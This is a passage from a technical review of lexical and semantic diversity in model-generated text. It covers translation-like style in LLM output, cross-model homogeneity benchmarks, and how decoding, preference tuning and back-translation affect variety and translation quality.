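Simplicity is one of the classic features of translated text, so another approach is to test whether models write like translators even when they have nothing to translate. Valentini and colleagues did this using the classifiers they had trained on original and human-translated speeches. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 the first sentence of a European Parliament speech and had them continue the speech in English, German, Spanish or Greek. For Pashto, which has little digital text, the models wrote openings of Wikipedia articles from their titles.

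The German classifier labelled 60% of Gemini's speeches and 38% of Llama's as translations, and the Spanish classifier labelled 57% and 35%. Both classifiers were more than 99% accurate on human text, so they almost never labelled speeches that people originally wrote in German or Spanish as translations. They gave that label to nearly all the text the models had translated.

English served as a control because a general machine style would show up there too. Some English output counted as translated, but the English figure dropped to almost nothing when the team limited the human data to confirmed native speakers. The German figures were still 18 to 26 points higher than the English.

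Llama's lower score in Spanish may not mean that its Spanish is more natural. Llama used the article *el* less than half as often as the human writers or Gemini did. Because the classifier treats frequent *el* as a sign of translation, this difference could have moved Llama's score towards "original".

The models' output may look translated because they do part of their processing in something close to English, as some studies of their internal workings suggest, or because they reproduce the translated text in their training data. The results for Greek and Pashto fit the second explanation better, since output in those languages looked less translated than output in German and Spanish, for which the web holds far more translations from English. The evidence for Pashto is weak because the Pashto classifier was only 87.5% accurate and some of the "original" Wikipedia articles may themselves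 be translations.

It is doubtful how much of this makes the text simpler. The models avoided rare words that mark German as translated, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"), and differed from native writers mainly in how often they used very common words. Native speakers noticed some of the differences. In a sample of 60 German sentences from all sources, the annotator marked none of Gemini's as translated but 37.5% of Llama's. In a Spanish sample of the same size, the figure was 28.6% for each model. However, the annotators were members of the research team, and the samples were very small.

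### Variety within one text and across many

Suppose ten people each write a 100-word text on the same topic. Each text has 70 different words, 40 that appear in all ten texts and 30 that appear in no other. Each text has a type-token ratio of 0.70, but together the texts have 40 + 300 = 340 different words in 1,000, a ratio of 0.34. If a model writes ten 100-word texts that all use the same 70 words, each text still has a ratio of 0.70, but the ratio for the whole set is 0.07.

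Real models lie between these cases, and Reinhart and colleagues' word counts show how they can be closer to the second. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human writers did, and "camaraderie" 162 times as often. An unusual word like this adds variety to a single text, but "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts and "amidst" in 27%, across genres from academic prose to television scripts.

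*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared the lexical diversity of text from eighteen models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.6, with that of human writing from before ChatGPT. The models wrote emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat messages. Every model scored higher than the human corpus on MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, in all four kinds of writing. In emails, where text lengths were most alike, the models scored between 107 and 150, and the human corpus scored 102.

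The human emails, though, came from employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. They were writing quick notes to colleagues rather than careful answers to a test prompt, so the comparison probably favors the models. Professional journalists or authors might well score higher. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that model vocabulary is poor. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that lexical diversity was the most useful feature for telling Gemini 3 Flash from human writers, and the fourth most useful for GPT-5.4 mini. This confirms that current models differ from people in lexical diversity, but it doesn't show which group scores higher.

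Roongta and colleagues also had each model do each task up to ten times and checked whether the first five words were the same. The scores work out at the following averages for the share of a model's attempts that began with its most common opening:

- Mistral Large, about 92%
- Claude Fable 5, about 69%
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 32%, the lowest of the eighteen

Greetings such as "Hi Carol" account for only a little of this repetition. Mistral Large was average among the models on MTLD, so measuring its texts one at a time would not reveal its repetition. Different models also produced the same openings. For one email task, 78% of outputs from the eighteen models began with the same five words, though the median across tasks was 20%.

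Phrases repeat in the middle of texts as well. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a wider variety of words and phrases than models do across a large collection. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the models' text and 870 times in the human corpus.

SlopBench can't show whether ten people would open an email in more varied ways than ten runs of a model, because nobody asked people to do its tasks. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) includes human answers for comparison. Each of its 390 open-ended prompts, in 13 languages, has about three answers by different volunteers, and 23 open-weight models answered each prompt 50 times. An embedding model turned every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,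 which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the human pairs. The eight exceptions all involved very small models whose answers outside English were partly gibberish. In Basque, people were more alike than different models were, perhaps because models write Basque less well than the other languages.

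Length could distort these figures, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. The team cut all answers to 500 characters and repeated the comparison between one model and several people, and the gap hardly changed. It also appeared when they counted shared four-character sequences instead of using embeddings. They didn't run these checks on the comparison between different models, so that comparison is less certain.

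Two texts can have similar embeddings but express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, which treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that models converge. Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and another that compared it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8, because they shared a topic and a format. The pairs in the 2025 paper exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than that paper suggested.

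The answers are also very similar in content. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so without human answers for comparison, it is unclear how much of this similarity is peculiar to models. Answers about time were also among the least diverse of those for the twelve topics they tested.

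Models may be becoming more similar to one another. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same open-ended prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and measured the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between answers from different companies' models. When the task was to list unusual uses for a common object, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On a broader set of 100 requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each prompt once, and the team didn't control for length or layout, so part of the drop may be due to newer models formatting their answers as similar tidy lists.

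Even so, text from different models can still be told apart. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the company behind 971 of 973 texts. But it failed with some newer models from other companies, attributing nearly every text by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. A corpus from several models can therefore be more varied than one from a single model, as Davey and colleagues' similarities of 0.750 and 0.857 also suggest, but only if the models write differently.

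## Why generated text loses variety

Text can lose variety when a model picks its words, when tuning changes the model's probabilities, or when the training data lacks some words. A single word choice can illustrate all three. Suppose human translators render the German *Anfang* as "beginning" 60% of the time and as "start" 40% of the time, and a translation model has learned exactly these probabilities. The entropy of the human choice is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two options.

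### Decoding

A decoding method that always picks the more likely word produces "beginning" every time. The entropy of the output drops to 0, even though the model's probabilities are correct. Plain sampling produces "start" 40% of the time and keeps the full 0.97 bits.

A setting called temperature covers the cases in between. At temperature T, sampling replaces the probability pᵢ of each option with

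pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probabilities become 0.36/0.52 = 0.69 and 0.16/0.52 = 0.31, and the entropy is 0.89 bits. As T approaches 0, the probability of the likelier option approaches 1. Low temperatures shrink the probabilities of rare options proportionally more. At T = 0.5 the probability of "start" falls by about a quarter, but an option with a probability of 1% against 99% falls to about 0.01%.

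Beam search looks for the most probable whole sentence, which has much the same effect as always choosing the more likely word. Suppose a sentence involves five independent choices, each between two options with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Of the 32 possible versions, the most likely one uses the 60% option every time and has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Human translators would write one of the other versions about 92% of the time, but a beam search that finds the most likely version returns it every time. In real text the probabilities depend on context, so beam search still chooses a less common word such as "start" in some sentences, and some variety remains.

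In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) picked ten words in the target-language training text, replaced every occurrence of each with one of two substitutes, chosen at a set rate, and trained a new model on the result. When they sampled from the model, the substitutes appeared at close to the set rate, whatever that rate was. With beam search, the more common substitute appeared far too often. In ordinary vocabulary too, sampled translations had roughly the same word frequencies as human ones, except for extremely rare words, while beam search overused common words and underused rarer ones.

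The team also collected ten new human translations of each of 500 English sentences into French and into German, then matched each machine translation to the most similar human one. For French, 200 translations from beam search matched an average of 5.0 different human translations per sentence, while 200 sampled translations matched 7.4.

Decoding affects length as well. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) compared human translations with samples and beam search output from models that translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. The samples were about as long as the human translations, while beam search output was usually shorter. Earlier research had found that a model's single most probable translation is often an empty string. This can happen because each uncertain word choice lowers a translation's probability. If a sentence involves twenty independent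 60/40 choices, its likeliest version has a probability of 0.6²⁰, about 1 in 27,000, so an empty output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is more likely than any actual translation. Beam search usually misses the empty string because it keeps only a few candidates at each step, but it still tends towards short output.

Back-translation typically used beam search when Burlot and Yvon made their comparison, so the short sentences and scarcity of rare words they found may come partly from decoding rather than from anything the model failed to learn. Decoding may also partly explain the overuse of *imagen* that Vanmassenhove and colleagues saw in Spanish.

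Decoding explains less of the lost variety in large language models, which usually sample. Gude and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.7 with nucleus sampling. That temperature changes a 60/40 choice between two words only to 64/36. The newer, tuned models also produced less varied text than the older base models at the same settings.

### Preference tuning

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers. Preference tuning then makes answers that people like more probable. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model to maximise

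average R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here R(y) is the predicted reward for answer y, π gives the new probabilities, and π_ref gives those of the reference model that training started from. The KL term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that movement.

As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows in a short derivation, setting the derivative to zero gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β + a constant. The best possible probabilities are therefore

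π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose raters mildly prefer "beginning", so that a sentence with it scores one unit higher on R/β than the same sentence with "start". The odds of "beginning" over "start" rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 2.72 = 4.08, which moves "beginning" from 60% to about 80% and cuts the entropy to 0.72 bits. If developers halve β, the same preference adds two units, and the share of "beginning" rises to 92%. At a tenth of the original β, "start" would appear about once in 33,000 times.

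In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude from this formula that loss of diversity often follows from the objective itself, not from a flaw in the training algorithm. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. But if two answers have exactly the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, so 60/40 stays 60/40 for any β.

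Tuning would then leave a choice between two equally good words alone, unless the ratings favour one of them for some other reason. They may well do so. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators tended to prefer the answers that a base model considered likelier, even when the answers were equally correct. Suppose this habit adds a bonus of α · log π_ref(y) to the reward. For equally good answers, the formula then becomes

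π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β),

which is the temperature formula with T = 1/(1 + α/β). If α equals β, the effect is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, and 60/40 becomes 69/31. But this change is in the model's weights, so plain sampling no longer restores the human proportions.

Tuned models can give one option a far higher probability than the others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that such models, when asked to pick at random among equally likely options, returned the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the favoured option led by more than 14 units of log probability, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

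Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) provide early experimental evidence in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then applied RLHF using about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, the fine-tuned and RLHF models each wrote 16 summaries. Both ran at temperature 1, so decoding can't explain the difference between them.

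The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied in their word sequences and embeddings. On a third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply one another, the two models hardly differed. The gap in variety between the models was also much smaller across summaries of different posts. Although less varied, the RLHF summaries were better according to GPT-4, which was used as the judge.

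According to the formula, a larger β should keep the model closer to its starting point and so preserve variety, but when Kirk and colleagues raised β, the summaries of each post became even less varied. The formula describes where perfect optimisation would end, and real training may stop somewhere quite different. Kirk and colleagues left the reason open.

### Which stage of tuning matters

Kirk and colleagues' comparison started from a fine-tuned model, so it couldn't show how much variety fine-tuning had removed. More recent studies use the Olmo models, whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) drew ten answers per prompt from each version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, at temperature 1. They measured how predictable each answer was to a separate base model that had been given the other answers.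 Less predictable answers raise the diversity score, and a correction keeps gibberish from scoring well.

The score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning. It then fell to 0.286 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and to 0.281 after a final round of reinforcement learning. About three quarters of the loss came before any preference tuning. But a base model often continues a prompt instead of answering it, so some of its variety may come from failing to do the task.

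*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 across 15 tasks. Think, a reasoning model, was fine-tuned on the output of only two teacher models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained on a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning or DPO. The table shows changes in diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

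| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models went through the same kinds of training but lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match its examples, so if the teacher model writes "beginning" nine times out of ten, the model trained on its text learns to do the same. After this stage, Think had little variety left for DPO to remove, while Instruct still had some.

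Other results also suggest that no single training stage always causes the loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' output is more varied than the text they should imitate, and that fine-tuning can correct both too much variety and too little.

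RL-Zero's result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy variety. Where its reward was pass or fail, all correct answers earned the same, so the reward didn't favour any one of them. Even so, the versions rewarded for working code kept 88% of the base model's diversity, compared with 99% for the one rewarded for following instructions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for narrowing under pass/fail rewards. A real model usually can't reproduce the ideal probabilities exactly, and when β is small, training favours whatever raises the share of correct answers, even if the model ends up producing only a few different ones. RL-Zero's variety also came with lower accuracy. It solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

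Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. On the instruction test, then, the models had narrowed their range of good answers.

The stories lost variety mostly in meaning rather than wording. In story writing, Think's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The word score may have started so low because base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, and this test used 0.6. A tuned model can still write many differently worded versions of nearly the same story. That would help explain why the models in Roongta and colleagues' test used a richer vocabulary than the human emails but opened their own emails so repetitively.

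### Rare words in finite samples

A model can also lack words because its training text happened not to contain them. If a word has frequency p, a random sample of n words lacks it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a word that people use once in a million words, a million-word sample has a 37% chance of missing it. The chance is 90% for a word ten times rarer and practically zero for one ten times more common. Common alternatives such as "start" are unlikely to be missing. If "start" makes up 40% of the translations of *Anfang*, and *Anfang* occurs only ten times in the training data, the chance that "start" never appears among them is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%.

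A million-word sample of human writing will miss some of the words that people use about once in a million words. This doesn't make the sample simpler than other human writing, because a second sample by the same people would miss about as many, though different ones. But a model trained on the first sample may never use the words missing from it, even in 100 million words of output. Human writers would use each of those words about 100 times in that much text. Such losses can accumulate over several rounds of training on model output.

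The calculation treats words as indivisible, but models that build words from smaller pieces can sometimes produce a word that was not in their training data. It also assumes that the model has no other source of words, but a large pretraining corpus contains far more rare words than a few million sentence pairs.

Finite samples also can't explain the missing French words in Vanmassenhove and colleagues' 2019 experiments, since every word had been in the training data. Besides the lack of word pieces in those experiments, decoding and imperfect learning are more likely causes.

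### Too much variety

So far the model's probabilities for *Anfang* have been perfect, but a real model also gives a little probability to wrong words. Suppose it gives "beginning" 57%, "start" 38% and the rarer but correct "outset" 2%, and spreads the last 3% over thousands of wrong tokens. Each wrong token is very unlikely, but unrestricted sampling picks one of them 3% of the time. If the token is only part of a word, the result may not be a word, as when the model follows "out" with "ling" instead of "set".

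Such errors can raise the number of different words above the human level. With the values used earlier to illustrate Heaps's law, a million words of human text contain 30,000 types and 100 million words contain 300,000. If one sampled word in 200 is a non-word and nearly all of these are different, they add about 5,000 types to the smaller corpus and 500,000 to the larger one. They outnumber the real words in the larger corpus because new real words appear ever more slowly as a corpus grows, while errors appear at a constant rate. *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Burchell, Birch and Heafield, 2022) found much larger vocabularies with unrestricted sampling than with beam search, including many "words" absent from the training data.

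Whole sentences can also be too varied. Ott and colleagues compared pairs of translations of the same sentence using BLEU, where a lower score means the two are less alike. For French, pairs of human translations scored 44.5 and pairs of model samples scored 28.6. For German, the scores were 32.1 and 24.2. The model's word frequencies were nearly right, but it spread its probability over too many different sentences. When the training data contained some exact copies of the source sentence in place of translations, the model also produced partial copies, which were not in the training data.

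*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) measured how predictable human English and different kinds of back-translated English were to a simple language model trained on human text. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was 75 for human sentences, 72 for beam search output, 87 for sampling from only the ten most likely tokens at each step, and 500 for unrestricted sampling. One sampled translation began with "Mr President", which had no counterpart in the German.

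Part of that jump may come from label smoothing, which the team used to train all its models. Label smoothing trains a model to give the correct token a probability of about 90%, rather than 100%, and to spread the other 10% evenly over the whole vocabulary. A model that met this target exactly would choose a token at random at one step in ten. Eikema and Aziz sampled from models trained without label smoothing, which may be one reason their samples stayed closer to human text.

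Nucleus sampling removes most of these errors. With a threshold of 90%, it would keep only "beginning" and "start" in the example and rescale them to exactly 60% and 40%. But it would also drop "outset", because it filters words only by probability, and a rare correct word can be as improbable as a wrong one.

Raising the temperature to make up for preference tuning has the same problem. Bringing an 80/20 choice back to 60/40 would require a temperature of about 3.5. A wrong token with an original probability of 0.01% would then be about 7% as likely as "beginning", and with thousands of such tokens, most of the output would be nonsense.

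Whether generated text is simpler than human text depends on both the model and the decoding method. Ott and colleagues' French translation system used too few rare words with beam search, but translations sampled from it differed from one another more than human translations did.

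## Translation systems trained on back-translated text

Researchers test how well a model learns from synthetic sources by pairing the same natural target sentences with different source sentences and training a translation system on each version. Any consistent difference in translation quality then comes from the source sentences.

### Human and machine sources for the same targets

Burlot and Yvon trained translation systems on the two English versions of Europarl whose text they had compared. They started with English-to-French and English-to-German systems trained on about 4 million sentence pairs from other subject areas, then continued training with nearly two million Europarl pairs. The table shows BLEU scores on the 2007 Europarl test.

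| Europarl pairs added | English to French | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25 | 21.36 |
| Forward translation (human English, machine French or German) | 31.93 | 21.97 |
| Back-translation, weak phrase-based system | 31.55 | 21.84 |
| Back-translation, strong phrase-based system | 32.99 | 23.33 |
| Back-translation, neural system | 33.30 | 23.00 |
| Human sentences on both sides | 35.10 | 26.74 |

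The last four rows use the same French or German targets. With neural back-translation, the French system gained about half as much as it did with human English, and the German system gained less than a third as much.

The rest of the gap must come from the English, but mistranslations in the synthetic English could be responsible rather than its simplicity. Mistranslations clearly matter, since the phrase-based system's output hardly helped. That system scored only 18.9 BLEU when translating French into English, compared with 31.1 for the neural system.

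Errors in synthetic text may matter more than its limited vocabulary. In Vanmassenhove and colleagues' 2019 study, the Transformer learned just as well from synthetic English with far fewer different words. The reverse system that produced this English was translating its own training sentences, so it probably made fewer mistakes than Burlot and Yvon's, which had never seen parliamentary text.

Other experiments with the same design also found a smaller gap. In *Back-Translation Sampling by Targeting Difficult Words in Neural Machine Translation*, Fadaee and Monz (2018) split 4.5 million German-English pairs in half, trained a reverse system on the first half, and used it to replace the human German in the second. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* trained the reverse system on 640,000 English-German pairs and used it to translate the German side of the other 4.5 million or so. The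 shares below use unrounded gains where the papers give them.

| Experiment | BLEU gain, machine sources | BLEU gain, human sources | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burlot and Yvon, English to French | 2.1 | 3.9 | 53% |
| Burlot and Yvon, English to German | 1.6 | 5.4 | 30% |
| Fadaee and Monz, German to English, 2014 news | 1.7 | 2.4 | 71% |
| *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, news | 2.2 | 2.7 | 83% |
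| *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, mixed text | 2.7 | 4.0 | 67% |

In the last three rows, the reverse system had trained on text from the same collection it translated, which may explain the higher shares.

### Easy pairs

With synthetic English, Burlot and Yvon's system improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while with human English it was still improving after 400,000 updates. Burlot and Yvon suspect that the synthetic pairs are easier, so the model soon fits them and begins to overfit, learning quirks of the training data that don't carry over to new text.

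Easier pairs can sometimes make better training data. Burlot and Yvon also trained systems on two samples of the natural English-French pairs, each with 10 million words, about a fifth of the total. One sample was random, and the other contained the pairs with the most regular word alignments. The system trained on the regular pairs scored 33.52 on the 2007 test, compared with 32.08 for the random sample. Similar word order therefore seems to help a model learn, at least when it has little data.

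The same two systems differed far more on a news test, scoring 32.16 and 23.05. Word order is unlikely to explain a gap of nine points. Adding all the natural pairs had raised the news score from 33.06 to 34.96, so adding a random fifth of them shouldn't have lowered it by ten points. Something else may have gone wrong in the random run. Choosing regular alignments may also have removed pairs that were poor translations of each other.

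A sentence pair is most regular when both sides are identical. Burlot and Yvon also tested this case, using each French or German sentence as its own source. They marked every source word as foreign so that the model couldn't confuse the French *resume* with the English *resume*. The model learned to copy almost perfectly, but it still improved at translating real English, from 31.25 to 32.01 for French and from 21.36 to 22.58 for German.

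They then made copying harder by deleting random source words and slightly shuffling the rest. The German score rose to 22.92, almost as high as with neural back-translation, even though the copied source text contained no English. The French score slipped to 31.87.

### Sampling and beam search

The main experiments in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* varied only the decoding method. The researchers trained a German-to-English system on 5.2 million real pairs and used it to translate 24 million German news sentences into English with each method. They then trained a separate English-to-German Transformer on each set of synthetic pairs combined with the real pairs. The table gives the average BLEU score over five years of news tests and the perplexity of the English text under a simple language model.

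| Synthetic English | Average BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (real pairs only) | 31.00 | 75 (human text) |
| Beam search | 31.78 | 72 |
| Greedy search (the likeliest token at each step) | 31.96 | not measured |
| Sampling from the ten likeliest tokens | 32.94 | 87 |
| Beam search with added noise | 33.43 | 2,824 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 33.51 | 500 |

Training on sampled back-translations raised the score by 2.5 points over training without synthetic data, about three times the gain from beam search. To add noise, the team deleted a tenth of the words, replaced another tenth with the filler "BLANK" and moved the others by up to three places. One noised sentence began "conflicting BLANK interpretations BLANK are of not". Training on such sentences worked about as well as training on sampled ones.

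Judged by perplexity alone, beam search output is almost as rich as human English. The perplexities come from a separate test with a weaker reverse system, but the difference between 72 and 75 is small either way. However, the forward model quickly learned to predict the German side of the training pairs from beam search output. The German was the same for every decoding method, and with beam search its perplexity during training fell below 2 after only five passes through the data.

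Every method except unrestricted sampling gave pairs that were easier to fit than the real ones. This comparison is less exact than the one among decoding methods, because the real pairs contained different German sentences and some came from noisy web data. The English from beam search thus looks nearly normal by itself, but the German follows from it very predictably, which measuring the English alone would not show.

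Regular pairs can be poor training data for two reasons. First, a model learns little from a token it already predicts well. In standard training, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The gradient is a fiftieth as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5.

Second, regular sources cover fewer of the wordings that users will type. If beam search always translates *Wohnung* as "apartment", then "flat" appears as its translation only in the forward model's real training pairs. Sampling would produce both words. The team likewise argues that varied sources prepare a model for the substitutions and changes of order in natural text.

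The result for noised text fits the first reason better. Deleting and shuffling words makes the German harder to predict but doesn't teach a model that "flat" can mean *Wohnung*. A rival explanation is that the noise lets the model identify which sources are synthetic.

The team also varied how often the model saw the real pairs. With beam search output, the model did much better when it saw the real pairs more often than their share of the data. With sampled or noised sources, seeing the real pairs more often did not help, presumably because the synthetic pairs were already hard enough.

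The ratio of synthetic to real pairs can greatly affect translation quality. When Fadaee and Monz added four synthetic pairs for every real one, their score on the 2014 news test rose from 26.7 to 29.1. With about ten for every real one, it fell to 22.8. The researchers who ran the decoding experiments later used 226 million synthetic pairs, more than 40 for each real one, and scored 35.0 on the English-to-German version of that year's test, a record at the time. But they showed the model each real pair 16 times as often as each synthetic one, so real pairs made up about a quarter of its training examples.

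### When real pairs are scarce

The team repeated the comparison with fewer real pairs. The reverse system scored 28.3 BLEU with all 5.2 million pairs, 24.3 with 640,000 and 13.5 with 80,000. Sampling worked better than beam search with 5.2 million and 640,000 pairs, but worse with 80,000. A weak reverse system assigns more probability to wrong words, and sampling picks these more often than beam search does.

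Bathla and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with a Llama model and only 1,000 real pairs. They sampled conservatively, with a temperature of 0.3 and a nucleus threshold of 90%, but beam search still gave better final models in both directions and for both languages.

| Final model translates | ChrF++, sampled sources | ChrF++, beam-search sources |
|---|---|---|
| English to Odia | 41.3 | 45.4 |
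| Odia to English | 55.2 | 61.3 |
| English to Swahili | 47.2 | 49.1 |
| Swahili to English | 48.7 | 51.1 |

The gap is larger for translation into English, especially from Odia. In that direction, the synthetic sources are in the language the model writes badly, so sampling is most likely to produce errors. On a test with other kinds of text, beam search raised the Odia-to-English score by about 8 points and the English-to-Odia score by only 2.5.

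Beam search output is both more regular and more accurate than sampled output. With a weak reverse system, the accuracy seems to matter more than the regularity, so scarce data doesn't make regularity valuable in itself.

### Variety of words and variety of structure

Sampling changes both the words and the structure of sentences. Burchell and colleagues tried to separate these effects for English-Turkish, which had about 200,000 real sentence pairs, and English-Icelandic, which had about 4 million. In each direction, they had the reverse system translate 3 million natural sentences three times each.

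They measured word variety as 100 minus the average BLEU score between versions of the same sentence. A higher result means the versions share fewer words and phrases. Changes in word order also affect the result, though less.

To compare structure, they parsed each version, replaced all the words with a placeholder and measured how much the parse trees differed. They could do this only for English because Turkish and Icelandic lacked good enough parsers.

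Turkish translations of the same English sentences contained 1.0 million different words with beam search, 3.4 million with nucleus sampling and 5.6 million with unrestricted sampling, though many of the extra words aren't real words.

Nucleus sampling nearly always produced the best final system, and unrestricted sampling usually scored slightly lower. Nucleus sampling raised the score by an average of 2.88 BLEU over the four directions, compared with 2.24 for the beam-search baseline. But the baseline had one translation of each sentence and the nucleus data had three, so part of the difference could come from the additional pairs.

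In a more convincing comparison, Burchell and colleagues also back-translated 9 million different sentences once each with beam search. Both kinds of sampling often gave better results with only a third as many target sentences. Several varied sources for one target can therefore help more than new targets with regular sources. Here too, the sampled pairs were harder to fit during training.

Burchell and colleagues also tried to vary structure more than words. They sorted the English sentences in the real pairs by the top-level split in their parse trees. One group, for example, had sentences that open with a prepositional phrase, followed by a subject and a verb phrase. They fine-tuned a separate reverse system on each of three large groups, so that each would tend to produce its group's structure, and had each system translate every sentence. Final systems trained on these translations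 did worse than those trained on translations produced by sampling. The team took this as evidence that lexical diversity matters more than syntactic diversity, and left further tests to later work.

Their own measurements only partly support that conclusion. The table gives the scores for the English sources.

| English translated from | Measure | Beam search | Structure groups | Nucleus sampling | Unrestricted sampling |
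|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Word variety | 31 | 42 | 79 | 84 |
| Turkish | Structural variety | 72 | 83 | 96 | 97 |
| Icelandic | Word variety | 23 | 77 | 89 | 92 |
| Icelandic | Structural variety | 66 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The Turkish nucleus translations were more varied in both structure and words, so either kind of variety could explain their better results. Only the Icelandic data holds structural variety roughly constant while word variety differs.

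The structural scores compare three versions of the same sentence rather than sentences across the corpus, so a corpus in which every sentence follows one of three patterns can score highly and still be quite monotonous.

The fine-tuned systems also produced content that was absent from the source but fit their patterns. One system translated an Icelandic sentence about Germans taking control and founding a large state as "The Icelandic Institute of Natural History". The nucleus translations of that sentence contained serious errors too, so errors may not account for the whole difference. Words may well matter more than structure, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because its two sets of data differ in accuracy as well as in kind of variety.

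### Choosing sentences and mixing systems

Developers can also add variety by choosing which sentences to back-translate. Fadaee and Monz noticed that back-translation helped most with target words that the model had predicted poorly, most of which were rare. So instead of selecting sentences at random, they back-translated natural sentences containing words whose average prediction loss was above 5, which corresponds to a typical probability of under 1%.

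For German to English, this raised the score on four years of news tests by 1.2 to 1.5 BLEU over random selection. Just choosing sentences with rare words brought 0.6 to 1.2 of those points. The largest improvement, 1.7 BLEU on one test, came from also requiring the words around the difficult word to resemble the contexts where the model had performed poorly. A loose resemblance worked slightly better than an exact match, perhaps because it allowed more varied contexts.

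All of this variety is in the human-written target text, so it can help a model handle rare target words even when the synthetic source text has a limited vocabulary.

Another approach is to have several systems translate the same sentences. Soto, Shterionov and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting Backtranslated Data from Multiple Sources for Improved Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on Basque-to-Spanish translation of clinical records. They translated 2 million Spanish sentences into Basque with four kinds of system and trained a Transformer on each set of translations. The first two columns of figures describe the Basque text and the systems that produced it.

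| Reverse system | MTLD of its Basque | BLEU of reverse system | BLEU of final system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 19.6 |
| Rule-based | 15.3 | 11.4 | 23.3 |
| Phrase-based | 13.8 | 9.4 | 22.5 |
| LSTM | 13.2 | 7.0 | 24.7 |
| Transformer | 13.8 | 12.2 | 25.7 |
| All four | – | – | 26.2 |

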